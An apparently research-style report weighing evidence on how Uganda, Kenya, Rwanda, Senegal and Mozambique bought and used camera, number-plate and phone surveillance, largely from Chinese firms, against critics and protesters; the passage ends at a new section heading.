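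Police and other security forces shot most of the dozens of people who died in riots and protests during the campaign. The cameras could have recorded those shootings too, but the police showed much less interest in identifying the shooters. When journalists asked Enanga whether any officer who had fired on unarmed civilians was under arrest, he didn't answer and listed the situations in which officers may shoot.

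The 2020 arrests support Wakabi's claim that Uganda identifies people even after protests have ended. His other claim, that it monitors opposition leaders, is less well documented. Quartz Africa cites rights groups as saying the authorities have used the cameras since 2019 to watch opponents' rallies, but it gives no example of a rally or of what the police did with the footage.

### Did Huawei technicians help to spy on Bobi Wine?

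In the best-known allegation about Huawei in Uganda, the Wall Street Journal (2019) reported that Ugandan intelligence officers had spent days in 2018 trying to get into the singer Bobi Wine's WhatsApp and Skype communications with spyware. When they failed, they asked for help from Huawei staff who worked in their offices at police headquarters. According to one senior officer, the technicians "worked for two days and helped us puncture through". They got into a WhatsApp group named after Wine's band. The authorities then stopped street rallies he had planned and arrested him and dozens of his supporters.

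The newspaper reported a similar case in Zambia, where Huawei technicians allegedly helped the government get into the phones and Facebook pages of opposition bloggers. Two of the company's experts located the bloggers and stayed in contact with the police units sent to arrest them.

The evidence is fairly strong. Reporters interviewed more than a dozen senior security officials who worked with Huawei in African countries, and saw internal Ugandan police documents that named the engineers. In Zambia, the ruling party had written on Facebook that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked the bloggers down. A party spokesman, who had no obvious reason to invent the claim, then told the newspaper that the telecoms regulator worked with Huawei to find people who spread "fake news".

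Huawei rejected the allegations completely. It said its own investigation had found no such activity and it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for it. Uganda's government spokesman confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with the police and intelligence agencies but wouldn't discuss interception. A presidential spokesman, Don Wanyama, later called the report "totally false", according to SecurityWeek.

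The newspaper claimed less than many later summaries suggest. It found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of the operations, that Beijing was spying, or that anything particular about Huawei's network made the operations possible. If its reporting is right, a few employees used spyware to help a customer, and they might have done the same in a country with no Huawei cameras. The case is therefore weak evidence about smart-city surveillance, but it does show how closely a supplier's staff can work with the security agencies that use its equipment.

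Huawei faced a related accusation in 2020, that its staff had helped track protesters with the cameras. An unnamed official told The Observer that the company had only installed the technology and that its staff took no part in the tracking. No published evidence contradicts him, and Ugandan operators could have run the searches themselves.

### The Russian number-plate scheme

Uganda has a second tracking system, which a different company supplies. In July 2021 the government announced an agreement with Joint Stock Company Global Security, a firm registered in Russia, for an Intelligent Transport Monitoring System. Museveni had called for electronic plates in 2018, after gunmen on motorcycles killed several prominent people. The company and the government are to run the system together for ten years, and then the government takes over.

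The new Ugandan plates contain a device with a SIM card, which reports the vehicle's position through the mobile phone network. This lets police at the national command centre follow a car on roads that have no cameras. The scheme also includes plate-reading and facial recognition cameras to complement the police network.

Owners must pay for the plates, which the government priced in 2023 at between $13 and $190. The government officially began the scheme on 1 November that year and extended digital plates to private vehicles on 6 January 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Uganda*.

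Members of parliament tried to examine the deal. In May 2023 a committee concluded that the government hadn't properly checked the company. One member told Human Rights Watch that the government had blocked a fact-finding trip to Russia and hadn't explained how it would protect the data. That October the deputy speaker moved a second inquiry to a classified committee. Only the committee's members, the security minister, the speaker and the president could see its findings. Parliament Watch, which follows Uganda's legislature, reports that allegations of irregular procurement were still growing nearly seven years after the 2019 launch.

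Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Uganda's Digital Number Plates Became Spy Tools* (2025) calls the scheme a powerful new tool of state surveillance, and the scheme's technical capacity justifies that description. The evidence that it has been used against critics is weaker. Human Rights Watch criticized the system in 2023, before most drivers had the plates, for what it could do, and did not name anyone the police had found with it.

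### The January 2026 election and its aftermath

Museveni won a seventh term on 15 January 2026, in an election held during an internet blackout. The authorities had detained hundreds of opposition supporters before the vote, according to a November 2025 UN report cited by the German broadcaster DW.

Soldiers besieged Bobi Wine's home from election day. He wrote on 16 January that he had escaped after they raided the compound and switched off its electricity and security cameras. He was still in hiding when Human Rights Watch (2026) described the siege on 28 January. The soldiers didn't need surveillance to find his house, and the only cameras in this account are his own, which could have recorded what the soldiers did. His escape also suggests a limit to the street camera network, which can't find someone who stays indoors. He is one of the most recognisable men in Uganda, yet he avoided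 capture for at least 12 days.

Later seizures followed the same pattern. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) reports that the security forces unlawfully seized at least five critics of Museveni and his son Muhoozi Kainerugaba, the armed forces commander, from mid-June to mid-July. The army also besieged the country's largest independent media company and forced it to stop work.

Muwanga Kivumbi, a deputy president of Bobi Wine's party, was among those soldiers seized. On 10 July, the day after his release on bail in another case, soldiers dragged him from his car at a police roadblock. They held him for 19 days at an undisclosed location before the authorities charged him with inciting violence and managing an unlawful society, according to Human Rights Watch. Soldiers could have located his car through a digital number plate, but no published evidence shows that they did. The authorities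 had just released him, so officers could have followed him instead.

In other cases, critics' own posts were enough to prosecute them. In August 2025 a court sentenced Elson Tumwine, a student, to two months in prison for a TikTok video that criticised Museveni and the speaker of parliament. He had gone missing in western Uganda in June and turned up in July at a police station about 230 kilometres away. It is not known how the authorities found him.

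The police also kept using the cameras against ordinary crime. In June 2026 security agencies arrested more than 2,300 people in greater Kampala in two weeks during a campaign against robbery, kidnapping and murder. allAfrica's *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown* (2026) describes a growing reliance on cameras. Because the same network serves purposes that many residents support, it is harder for critics to argue for removing it.

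### Kenya's police network

Kenya's system began in 2014, after the Westgate attack. The government hired Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, to build a police communication and camera network with Huawei equipment. The contract was worth 14.9 billion shillings, about $170 million at the time. The 2026 study's figure of $219 million may include later costs.

The network's almost 2,000 cameras "include facial recognition capacity", according to *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)* by EPIC, an American privacy research centre. According to a 2024 article on allAfrica, the cameras can also recognise number plates, and the government manages them with Safaricom and Huawei.

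Safaricom helped build Kenya's police cameras and also holds the call and location records of most Kenyans with a phone, which makes it harder to tell how activists were found. If police found someone "through Safaricom", they may have used either the cameras or the records.

### Abductions after the 2024 and 2025 protests

In June 2024 young Kenyans, organising mostly through social media and without party leaders, held large protests against a bill to raise taxes. On 25 June some of them stormed parliament, and police shot protesters dead. President William Ruto withdrew the bill the next day. Over the following months, men in plain clothes, often in unmarked cars, seized activists and online critics. By late December the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, a state body, had counted 82 abductions since June, with 29 people still missing.

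The police denied involvement. Ruto promised in December to stop the abductions, and in May 2025 he said that everyone taken had returned to their families. His promise seems to conflict with the police denial, although he didn't say who was responsible.

Street cameras are an unlikely explanation for some of the abductions. In December, Billy Mwangi, a student who had posted an image of Ruto in a coffin, disappeared from a barber's shop in Embu, a town more than 100 kilometres from Nairobi. He came home in January. The police camera network was in Nairobi and Mombasa. His post probably drew the abductors' attention, and they could then have found him through his phone or someone who knew him, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

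Protests returned in June 2025, after Albert Ojwang, a teacher and blogger, died in police custody. Officers had arrested him over posts on X about a senior police commander. Kenya's police oversight authority found that someone had tampered with the security cameras at the station where he was held. Like the cameras at Bobi Wine's house, they might have recorded the security forces.

### Did the authorities trace people through their phones?

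There is more evidence of phone tracking than of camera surveillance, though much of it is indirect. A phone regularly connects to nearby masts, and the phone company's records of those connections show roughly where it has been, often to within a few hundred metres in a city. This works in homes, barber's shops and small towns, where there are no police cameras. Kenyans must also register their SIM cards, so a phone number is usually linked to a name.

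In October 2024 the Kenyan newspaper *Nation* reported that security agencies had long had wide access to Safaricom's customer data and used it to track and capture suspects. Safaricom denied this and said it gives customer data to the authorities only under a court order. It had said the same in June, when protesters accused it of helping the police find them. Amnesty International interviewed 31 young activists for a report published in November 2025, which mainly documented online threats, harassment and smears. Many of the activists believed the state was watching their phones, but this doesn't prove that anyone used Safaricom's records in a particular abduction.

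Even if Safaricom's denial is true, the police may have other ways to locate a phone. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, named the Kenyan government as a likely customer of Circles, a company whose products can locate phones and intercept calls and texts. The products exploit weaknesses in the signals that phone networks exchange, so a customer doesn't need the local phone company's help.

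The firmest evidence comes from the phones of two filmmakers. Police arrested them in May 2025 and accused them of working on a BBC documentary about the shootings at parliament, which they denied. Citizen Lab later examined the phones and found that someone had installed FlexiSPY, a commercial spyware program, while the police had them. But the police already had both men in custody when they took the phones, so the case doesn't show how police find people in the first place.

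Kenya's interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, said in June 2026 that the country had no central system to match footage with identity records and no facial recognition database for comparing camera images with government photographs. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that cameras identified many protesters in 2024 and 2025. *Nairobi to Get Facial Recognition Cameras First* (Kamau, 2026) reports that investigators often looked through footage by hand and then asked the public to identify suspects.

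Murkomen was arguing for a new purchase, so he had a reason to play down what the police already had. His account is compatible with the claim that the cameras have "facial recognition capacity", because the software may have had no government photographs to search. It also does not rule out a small watchlist of known activists, using photographs the police could have taken from social media. Police may also have found a protester through both a camera and an informer, if a neighbour recognised a picture from police footage.

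### The new camera plan of 2026

The Kenyan government now wants the capability that Murkomen said it lacked. It plans to put cameras in Nairobi, Mombasa, Kisumu, Nakuru, Eldoret and Nyeri and link them to the photographs in the national registration database. This would cost up to 25 billion shillings (about $190 million), close to the 2026 study's figure for the existing network.

The official reason for the cameras changed within days. When Murkomen announced them on 14 June, he cited pickpocketing, theft and gangs of children in central Nairobi, according to *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club* (Ngugi, 2026). By 24 June, the day before the second anniversary of the storming of parliament, the stated purpose was to identify "goons", his word for people whom politicians hire to loot and destroy property during protests, according to Capital FM's *Govt Plans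 Sh25bn Facial Recognition System to Track Protest “Goons”* (2026).

Violence by hired groups harms shopkeepers and also peaceful marchers, whom the police may blame for it. Murkomen said that the constitution protects peaceful assembly but not arson and looting. But to pick out a looter in a crowd, facial recognition software has to analyse the faces of everyone around him, including peaceful protesters, and a link to the identity register would let police name them too. Murkomen also said that the system would build a larger dataset over time and let officers verify identities in real time. He promised to keep the cameras out of homes and hotels, but that doesn't protect people who march in public.

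Ngugi asks who will hold the footage and for how long, who may see it, and whether foreign governments or private companies could get it. When he wrote, the government had published no technical standards or arrangements for independent oversight. Murkomen told Capital FM that procurement was in its final stages and that the system would be in place in three to six months, which means between late September and late December 2026. Two days later, Kamau reported that the government aimed to finish procurement within two months.

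On the anniversary itself, the police relied on roadblocks, an older method that doesn't require identifying anyone. They shut down much of Nairobi to prevent a memorial march for the people killed in 2024, according to AFP's *Massive police deployment blocks Kenya protest anniversary* (2026). The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, asked the High Court to find the police in contempt of earlier orders. The police chief replied that the roadblocks were a lawful response to security threats and hadn't breached those orders, as reported in allAfrica's *Inspector General Defends June 25 Security Measures, Denies Police Defied Court Orders* (2026).

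An earlier case about Huduma Namba, a national digital identity scheme, may matter more for the cameras. Kenyan judges paused the scheme, partly because no practical legislation protected the biometric data that the state and its corporate partners would process. They also ordered the government to assess the effect on data protection. The government appealed, and the ruling was about an identity scheme, so it doesn't bind the camera project directly. But the new plan would use the state's identity photographs for a purpose most people didn't expect when they applied for an identity card, and opponents could ask a court to require the same assessment before the police switch the system on.

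## What has been built in Rwanda, Senegal and Mozambique?

Rwanda's documented cameras are mainly on roads and at junctions, Senegal has a Huawei network in 13 cities, and Mozambique ordered cameras for its two largest southern cities as part of a system for intercepting phone calls. The evidence of what the three governments bought is fairly good, but there is very little evidence of how they use it. Ugandan police credited cameras with arrests after a protest, but no similar police statement is known from these three countries.

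| | Rwanda | Senegal | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart cameras in the 2026 study | 849 | 500 | 450 |
| Cost in the 2026 study | not given | $167 million | $147 million |
| Main known contractor | AOS, an affiliate of Korea Telecom | Huawei | ZTE |
| Known finance | state budget | Chinese loan and grant | Chinese loan |
| Operator | national police | police and other security forces | probably the presidential guard |
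| Evidence of use against critics | none known | one academic's account | none known |

### Rwanda: a partial price and a Korean contractor

Part of the Rwandan cost missing from the study was public years earlier. In 2018 the Rwanda Information Society Authority, the government's technology agency, asked for 5 billion Rwandan francs (about $5.8 million) to install 349 cameras in Kigali, according to The New Times' *Rwf5bn earmarked CCTV surveillance system Kigali*. That is about $17,000 per camera, including poles, towers, optical fibre and power supply. At that price, all 849 cameras would cost roughly $14 million. The true figure could be much higher, because this was a budget request and the article doesn't mention a command centre. Still, Rwanda's missing spending would probably add little to the study's $2 billion.

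No published breakdown of the 849 is known. The number is exactly 500 more than the 349 in the budget request, so the study's total may include a later batch of 500, or the round difference may be a coincidence.

The agency planned three or four cameras per site, at main junctions, an industrial zone on the edge of the city and other places where many people meet. Antoine Sebera, its chief innovation officer, said the cameras would deter criminals and make investigations easier. He also mentioned the safety of the growing number of high-profile business visitors to Kigali. He presented the purchase as part of making the city "smarter", an aim the government was then turning into national policy. *Smart City Rwanda Masterplan* (Rich, Westerberg and Torner, 2019) set out a vision for the country's cities and related it to the national urbanisation policy.

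By January 2020, Kigali's main roads had cameras. Rwanda Today's *Should public worry about privacy of data?* (2020) reported that the police chief, Dan Munyuza, called the network a presidential directive and said some cameras read number plates and sent them in real time to a command post at police headquarters. He didn't mention facial recognition. A police spokesman said the force's own internal procedures governed how it stored the data.

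The best-documented contractor is AOS, a non-Chinese company that began in 2014 as a joint venture between the Rwandan government and Korea Telecom. The New Times' *Liberation Day AOS celebrates digital progress in Rwanda*, a promotional article, credits it with the first phase of a "Public Surveillance CCTV and Vehicle Enforcement System". AOS also operates the national data centre and, in *Who We Are*, claims a share of the credit for security in Kigali. Rwanda is therefore presumably one of the three countries that bought from South Korea, according to Ozibo.

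The study's finding that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries could still be correct, because AOS combines other companies' products into a working system, and the cameras may be Chinese. If they are, Rwanda bought Chinese parts without the Chinese financing and contractor that usually come with them, since the known money came from its own budget and the known contractor is Korean-affiliated. CSIS leaves Rwanda off its list of nine countries that use Chinese smart-city surveillance, but this is weak evidence that Rwanda doesn't use it, because the list also omits Senegal and Mozambique, where Chinese companies clearly won the main contracts.

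### Traffic cameras as surveillance

The name of AOS's project mentions both public surveillance and vehicle enforcement, and much of what the Rwandan police have described since is about catching drivers. They installed their first speed camera in July 2019 in Bugesera, a district south of Kigali, then added hundreds more in the capital and on highways, according to Rwanda National Police's *How speed enforcement cameras work*. UNECA's *Digitalisation of enforcement of road traffic laws in Rwanda* (2022) describes other cameras that photograph cars running red lights or using the wrong lane.

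In October 2023 the next police chief, Felix Namuhoranye, said that traffic cameras would soon also detect uninsured vehicles, missing inspection certificates, unfastened seat belts and drivers using their phones. allAfrica reports that the police, insurers, the tax authority and the vehicle inspection department had already set up a shared information system containing all the details of each vehicle.

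Road safety is a good reason to have such cameras, and a government could justify them more easily than a network that follows pedestrians. But if the police keep every plate reading, not only those of offenders, they have a record of where everyone drives. A camera that can spot a missing seat belt also photographs the driver through the windscreen, and the police could run facial recognition on the picture if it were sharp enough. It is not known whether they do either.

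The police speak openly about wider surveillance. Oscar Sakindi, who heads their information technology department, says the force has too few officers to cover every street but uses "cameras and drones monitoring key zones". He is quoted in *Inside Rwanda Police's high-tech shift to safer, smarter policing*, an article by Mugiraneza, a police inspector. According to the article, officers also wear body cameras, which the force uses against misconduct and bribery at traffic stops.

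### What silence means in Rwanda

There is no known published case of Rwandan police using a street camera to find a critic. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because the people who could uncover misuse of the cameras risk arrest if they publish it. Few journalists, activists or opposition members in Rwanda dare to criticise the government in public, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026). A similar lack of cases in Kenya is more informative, because journalists, a state human rights commission and foreign researchers all investigated the abductions there.

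Global Voices mentions Kigali's cameras in an article about how Rwanda monitors its opponents, but the methods it describes are cyber-surveillance, threats and violence, often against exiles, whom cameras in Kigali can't record. The article is therefore not evidence of hidden misuse of the cameras. On 19 June 2025 the authorities arrested Victoire Ingabire, the leader of an unregistered opposition party, at her home, which they probably didn't need cameras to find.

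### Senegal: a whole digital programme counted as cameras

Senegal's figure of $167 million almost certainly covers far more than its cameras. On 8 February 2018 the government signed a loan of 1.05 billion yuan with China Eximbank for the first phase of a programme called Smart Senegal, with Huawei as contractor. At the exchange rate of the time, about 6.3 yuan to the dollar, that is $167 million. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan* lists five parts:

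- Safe City, which includes the cameras
- computer networks and teaching platforms for schools and universities
- centres in every department of the country where people can use government services
- a connection to a submarine internet cable
- public Wi-Fi.

The programme also built a national data centre at Diamniadio, outside Dakar. The costs of the programme's five parts aren't public. If they had cost the same, Safe City would have taken about $33 million of the loan, a fifth of the amount in the study. Because the loan also paid for the other parts, Senegal's very high cost per camera is meaningless. This other spending and Nigeria's police radio network make it less certain that the 11 governments spent $2 billion on camera surveillance alone.

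On the same day as the loan, China gave a grant of 200 million yuan (about $32 million) for the programme, according to AidData's *Chinese Government provides RMB 200 million grant in 2018*. The finance ministry also lists a $150 million Chinese loan from August 2018, which may be a second loan or another record of the first. AidData assumes an interest rate of 2% over 20 years because China Eximbank usually lends on those terms for this type of loan.

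ZTE, another Chinese company, sold Senegal a police network before Huawei did. It offered the network in 2007 and first ran a trial in Dakar because officials worried about its security. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $8.5 million loan*, Senegal borrowed 225 million yuan in 2012 for a second phase, which included 120 cameras around the country. Huawei meanwhile built the government's own data network, so it had been working for the state for more than a decade when Smart Senegal began.

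Ibrahima Niang, who teaches at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar, gives the fullest account of Senegal's present system. In *Chinese Huawei Group and the Building of Senegalese Digital Grammar*, Niang (2025) counts nearly 500 smart cameras in 13 cities, linked to five command centres, and at least 625 communication devices for the security forces. The cities include Dakar and its suburbs, Thiès, Touba, Saint-Louis and Ziguinchor. None is near the border with Mali, where the threat from armed groups is greatest. The system's official purpose is to prevent danger and to respond faster to accidents, fires and assaults.

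### The arrests of 2021 to 2024

Protests and riots broke out repeatedly in Senegal after prosecutors charged Ousmane Sonko, the main opposition leader, with rape in 2021. He denied the charge, and his supporters saw it as an attempt to keep him out of the next presidential election. Niang writes that the authorities arrested 2,000 members of Sonko's party, Pastef, between 2021 and 2024, and that they relied heavily on the Safe City system to find rioters, including at the University of Dakar.

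Niang works at that university, but he cites no police statement, court file or witness for this serious claim. He also doesn't say how many of the 2,000 arrests involved a camera. Police can catch rioters on the spot without cameras, and many of those arrested were members of a known party.

Niang is also wrong to say that the cameras could "unmask" rioters with built-in "ELTE technology". Huawei's eLTE is a wireless network, which can carry a picture of a masked student but can't identify him. In Nairobi it connects police command centres to cameras and officers' handsets, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya smartens up on city communication*. The police could still have identified masked protesters in other ways, because some facial recognition software can match a partly covered face and footage might show someone before he put on his mask.

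Senegal's police plausibly used the cameras during the unrest. The network was in the cities where the unrest took place, Niang describes it as working, and any police force would want footage of a riot. No published evidence supports his stronger claim that the arrests relied heavily on the network.

### What changed when the opposition took power

Pastef won the presidency in March 2024, bringing to power people whom the police had arrested during the unrest. The new government has expanded the state's video surveillance instead of dismantling it.

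In 2025 the West African Development Bank (BOAD) listed a 40 billion CFA franc (€61 million) project for Senegal's internal security forces that combines a mobile communications network with a "comprehensive video surveillance system". The project is meant to provide complete coverage of Dakar, Diamniadio and the resort town of Saly, according to BOAD's *Strengthening the electronic communications capacities of the internal security forces* (2025). The government also plans cameras to detect traffic offences in Dakar and a traffic control centre, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Senegal Moves Toward Smart Transport for Safer Mobility*.

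A third project monitors the police as well as the public. In February 2026 the interior minister, Mouhamadou Bamba Cissé, announced 2,500 body cameras for traffic officers, linked to digital ticketing so that drivers hand over less cash. The aim is to reduce bribery, according to *Senegal to Deploy 2,500 Body Cameras to Curb Roadside Corruption* (Njoya, 2026).

A new government has ordinary reasons to keep such a system. Cameras are useful for emergencies and traffic, and Senegal has to repay the Chinese loan whether or not it uses them, until 2038 on AidData's assumed terms. A regional bank is financing the 2025 project, which is evidence that Senegalese demand doesn't depend on Chinese credit. The bank's summary doesn't name a supplier, so Huawei could still get the work.

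### Mozambique: cameras inside an interception project

Mozambique's 450 cameras were part of a larger purchase, the National Command Information Network. It included cameras in Maputo, the capital, and neighbouring Matola, and a centre where the presidential guard, the Casa Militar, could intercept phone calls, text messages and internet traffic. The government ratified a $149.5 million loan from China Eximbank for the network on 15 December 2014, a month before President Armando Guebuza left office. ZTE's contract was worth $140 million, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $149.4 million loan for National Command Information Network Project*.

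The study's $147 million lies between the two amounts and probably refers to the same project. If so, it includes the cost of phone and internet interception, which the study otherwise excludes. The share spent on cameras is unknown.

The deal became public through leaks. Global Voices' *The Government of Mozambique is “Spying on its Citizens”, According to @Verdade* (2016) describes the findings that the newspaper @Verdade published in May 2016, including the role of the president's family in the project. Guebuza's son Mussumbuluku had signed a consultancy agreement with ZTE through a company called Msumbiji Investment Limited. Under the agreement, which AidData quotes, Msumbiji was to "pressure the Government of Mozambique to accept the project" and to secure the Chinese loan. ZTE agreed to pay Msumbiji 8% of the contract price, or $11.2 million.

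Another newspaper, Canal de Moçambique, reported instead that the government hired Msumbiji without considering other offers and that Msumbiji subcontracted the work to ZTE, according to Global Voices' *Welcome to Mozambique* (2016). The wording of the consultancy agreement makes AidData's version more likely. In both versions, a company belonging to the president's son profited from a surveillance system that the president's guard was to run.

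Canal de Moçambique reported in July 2016 that installation of the cameras had begun, but AidData couldn't establish whether or when the project was completed. Mozambique's finances collapsed in the same period. The government missed a payment on its international bonds in January 2017, and by April 2018 it owed China $2.02 billion and had obtained more time to start repaying. A shortage of money could have stopped the work or left the cameras without maintenance, as it did in Nigeria.

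ZTE may also have exaggerated some of the system's functions to sell it. According to the published documents, the company told officials that the system could read WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in April 2016, so after that the centre couldn't have read messages just by intercepting them on the network.

Maputo also has a second, smaller camera system, separate from the one that belongs to the presidential guard. Club of Mozambique reports that South Korea donated about $7 million for a road safety project that installed cameras to detect traffic violations.

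### Who could check on the system?

Very few people outside the presidency could find out how Mozambique uses surveillance. *Surveillance as a mechanism of political control in Mozambique*, by Nhanale and Nhamirre, examines oversight of the State Intelligence and Security Service (SISE). The service reports to the president, who has usually also led the ruling party, Frelimo. Its head never has to answer to parliament in public, but gives an annual report to a committee made up mostly of security officials.

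The rules on interception conflict. The service's regulation requires phone companies to let it install interception equipment, while a 2016 telecommunications law requires a judge's approval for interception in criminal investigations. Defaming the president or a minister is a crime against state security, so an agency charged with protecting the state can treat criticism as part of its job.

Outside experts are rare because the law places intelligence officers in a reserve tied to the service instead of letting them retire, which makes it hard for them to join a group that scrutinises the service. The Centre for Public Integrity, where Nhamirre used to work, is one of the few organisations that monitor the security sector, and it concentrates on spending.

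The chapter is about SISE, the intelligence service, but the camera contract named the Casa Militar, the presidential guard, so the chapter doesn't establish who monitors the cameras. Both bodies answer to the president, though, and nothing suggests that the guard faces stricter scrutiny than SISE.

Mozambique has required people to register their SIM cards since 2010, and a 2023 decree extended the rules to cover subscribers and devices. The telecommunications regulator said it wanted every user to be identifiable and to ensure that "we are able to track them". Officials are not known to have given a similar explanation for putting street cameras under the presidential guard.

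### The crackdown after the October 2024 election

The authorities declared Frelimo's candidate, Daniel Chapo, the winner of the presidential election of 9 October 2024. His main opponent, Venâncio Mondlane, rejected the result and called for protests, which lasted for months. Security forces fired on demonstrators, and civil society groups counted more than 300 deaths.

The cameras' role in this is unknown. No published police statement or court case is known to link an arrest to them, and officers who shoot into a crowd or arrest people at a barricade don't need to identify anyone first. Mondlane left the country that October, so street cameras could not track him, and he addressed his supporters in live broadcasts on Facebook. *Mondlance charged inciting treason* (Open University, 2025) reports that prosecutors had charged him by late July 2025, but his speeches were public, so finding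 them required no surveillance.

Working cameras could also have provided evidence against the government's side. Gunmen killed Mondlane's lawyer, Elvino Dias, in his car in Maputo ten days after the vote. A network that reads number plates or covers main roads might have recorded the gunmen's vehicles.

### Do Mozambique's cameras stand where the opposition is concentrated?

The study's announcement, carried by IPS, presents as a finding that Mozambique has put its cameras "in locations where political opposition is concentrated", but includes no data to support this. To support the claim, the researchers would need at least a list of camera sites and a measure of opposition support near each one. Wakabi's more cautious claim that this has "reportedly" happened fits the public evidence better.

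The choice of cities doesn't support the claim well. When the government bought the system, the opposition was strongest in the centre and north, and an opposition party ran Beira, Quelimane and Nampula. The cameras went to Maputo and Matola in the south, where Frelimo had traditionally done well. Mondlane later became very popular in both cities, but officials had chosen them about a decade before the 2024 election.

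The claim is more plausible if "opposition" means street protest. Nhanale and Nhamirre describe three waves of demonstrations, mainly in Maputo, in 2008, 2010 and 2013. A government worried about another wave would have had a political reason to watch the capital. It would also have had ordinary reasons, since Maputo has the ministries, embassies and some of the country's busiest roads.

The chapter also reports some cameras along unspecified parts of National Road 1, which runs the length of the country. Cameras near Maputo would mostly film commuters. Further north, in Sofala province, fighters from the opposition movement Renamo attacked traffic on the road from 2013. Cameras there would be in an opposition area, but the attacks would be enough to explain why they were installed.

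Within Maputo and Matola, population could produce the same pattern. The two cities had about 2.1 million residents at the 2017 census, or one camera for every 4,700 people even if all 450 cameras were there. With so few, any police force would start with crowded places and main junctions. If neighbourhoods favouring the opposition had 70% of the cameras and 70% of the residents, they would be no more heavily watched than other neighbourhoods. If they had 70% of the cameras but only 40% of the residents, they would have three and a half times as many cameras per person as other neighbourhoods, a difference that population alone would not explain.

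Crime or the location of government buildings might still explain where the cameras were placed. A proper test would compare neighbourhoods that have similar population, traffic, recorded crime and distance from official buildings but voted differently. It should use election results from before the installation, because later ones can't have influenced the choice of sites. If opposition areas still had clearly more cameras, political targeting would be the most likely reason. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the claim of political targeting is a reasonable suspicion, and population and traffic are enough to explain what is known about the sites.

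### Which gaps could be filled?

In all three countries, spending on surveillance is better documented than its use, because loans and budgets pass through banks, ministries and parliaments. Rwanda's agency had to present its request to legislators, and Senegal's government recorded its loan payments in a public aid database, but Mozambique's contract became public only because someone leaked it. The police or the presidential guard keep the lists of camera sites, watchlists and search records, and none of the three governments is known to have published any.

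Without a maintenance log or a visit to the command centre, it is unclear whether Mozambique has a working system that could be misused. Rwanda's cameras evidently work, but the available records don't show what the police do with journeys they have recorded but have no reason to investigate.

Senegal has the best prospects for disclosure, because a party whose members were arrested now controls the files. The police should know which arrests between 2021 and 2024 began with a camera image, and the government could publish the number without naming anyone. Niang wrote in October 2025, a year and a half after the change of government, that there had still been no public debate about the cameras' use against political opponents.

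## Do cameras deter people from protest, journalism and organising?

Surveillance has made activists and journalists in Uganda and Zimbabwe more cautious, but they mostly describe informers and infiltrated chat groups. No known study has measured how much street cameras add to that caution in any of the 11 countries. The best statistical evidence that facial recognition reduces protest comes from China.

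### How can a camera in a public street invade privacy?

Neighbours, shopkeepers and police officers don't need a man's permission to look at him as he walks down a street, so it isn't obvious what he loses when a camera films him.

The usual reply is that most people who see a man in the street don't know his name, soon forget him, and see him in only one place. Facial recognition can identify him, stored footage lets an officer check where he was on a past day, and a camera network can link sightings of him from different places. He might visit a clinic every other Tuesday, a mosque on Fridays and an opposition party's office once a month. No single witness would see all of these visits, but a search of his stored sightings could suggest his health, religion and politics in a few seconds.

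In the announcement carried by IPS, Wakabi objects to "recording, analysing, and retaining" people's facial images in public without their consent. The objection to analysing and keeping the images is stronger than the one about consent, because the operators of a street camera could not get consent from everyone who passes.

How much privacy people lose therefore depends on what the system does with the images. A camera with no recognition software that overwrites its footage after a few days isn't very different from an officer on the corner. Checking every face against a short watchlist is more intrusive, even if the system immediately deletes the faces that don't match. A searchable archive of everyone's movements is far more intrusive than either.

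### How a chilling effect works

Surveillance can also have a chilling effect, in which people give up something lawful, such as joining a march, because they believe the authorities are watching and expect to suffer for taking part. Showing that this has happened requires separate evidence of the belief, the expectation and the decision to give up the activity.

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
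|---|---|
| Belief in being watched | Surveys of whether people think the cameras can identify them |
| Expected punishment | Interviews or surveys about what people think would happen if the police identified them |
| Changed behaviour | A comparison of what similar people do with and without the cameras |

A broken camera can keep people away if they think it works, and people who haven't noticed a working camera won't be deterred by it, so the number of cameras in a country is a poor measure of how many people they deter. People can also be deterred without expecting a specific punishment. Stevens, Fussey and colleagues (2023) note in *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* that some people simply don't want to attract the state's attention.

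The hardest step is showing that surveillance changed people's behaviour. In *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) quote the American legal scholar Daniel Solove, who says nobody can know for certain what people would have said or done without the surveillance. He adds that if courts take people's word for it, anyone can claim to have been deterred, but if courts demand proof, it will often be impossible to produce.

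Researchers have partly solved this problem for online surveillance. Stevens and colleagues describe studies that compared Google searches and Wikipedia page views before and after Edward Snowden revealed secret American surveillance programmes in 2013. In experiments, participants reminded of government surveillance became less willing to share political views online.

There is no known comparable study of street cameras in an African country. Paradigm Initiative's *Smart Cities, Safe Citizens* (2024) drew on 203 responses to an online survey about smart cities in Zimbabwe and the views of seven other respondents. Most participants lived in Harare or Bulawayo and all were comfortable with digital technology, so they can't represent the country's 15 million people.

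Indirect evidence comes from Medellín, where the sight of new cameras apparently deterred offenders. Peaceful protesters might react the same way, but only if they expect trouble for doing something legal.

### What the 2026 study collected

Wakabi told CIVICUS that activists and journalists are less willing to attend protests because they fear the police will identify and later arrest them. He also said that activists and journalists censor themselves, and that civil society organisations report more anxiety about the risks to their members and partners.

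These accounts are evidence that some activists believe the cameras can identify them and expect to be punished. They are weaker evidence of changed behaviour, since the published summaries don't include how many people the researchers asked or how many protests anyone missed. In *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries*, Shinn (2026) writes that the study found a chilling effect on "ordinary citizens and journalists". The claim about ordinary citizens goes beyond what Wakabi described, and no published figures support it.

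According to ADF Magazine, the study found that none of the 11 countries gives citizens an adequate remedy for surveillance errors. Even people who have done nothing wrong may therefore have reason to worry, because a false match could harm someone who only walked past a demonstration.

### Interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe

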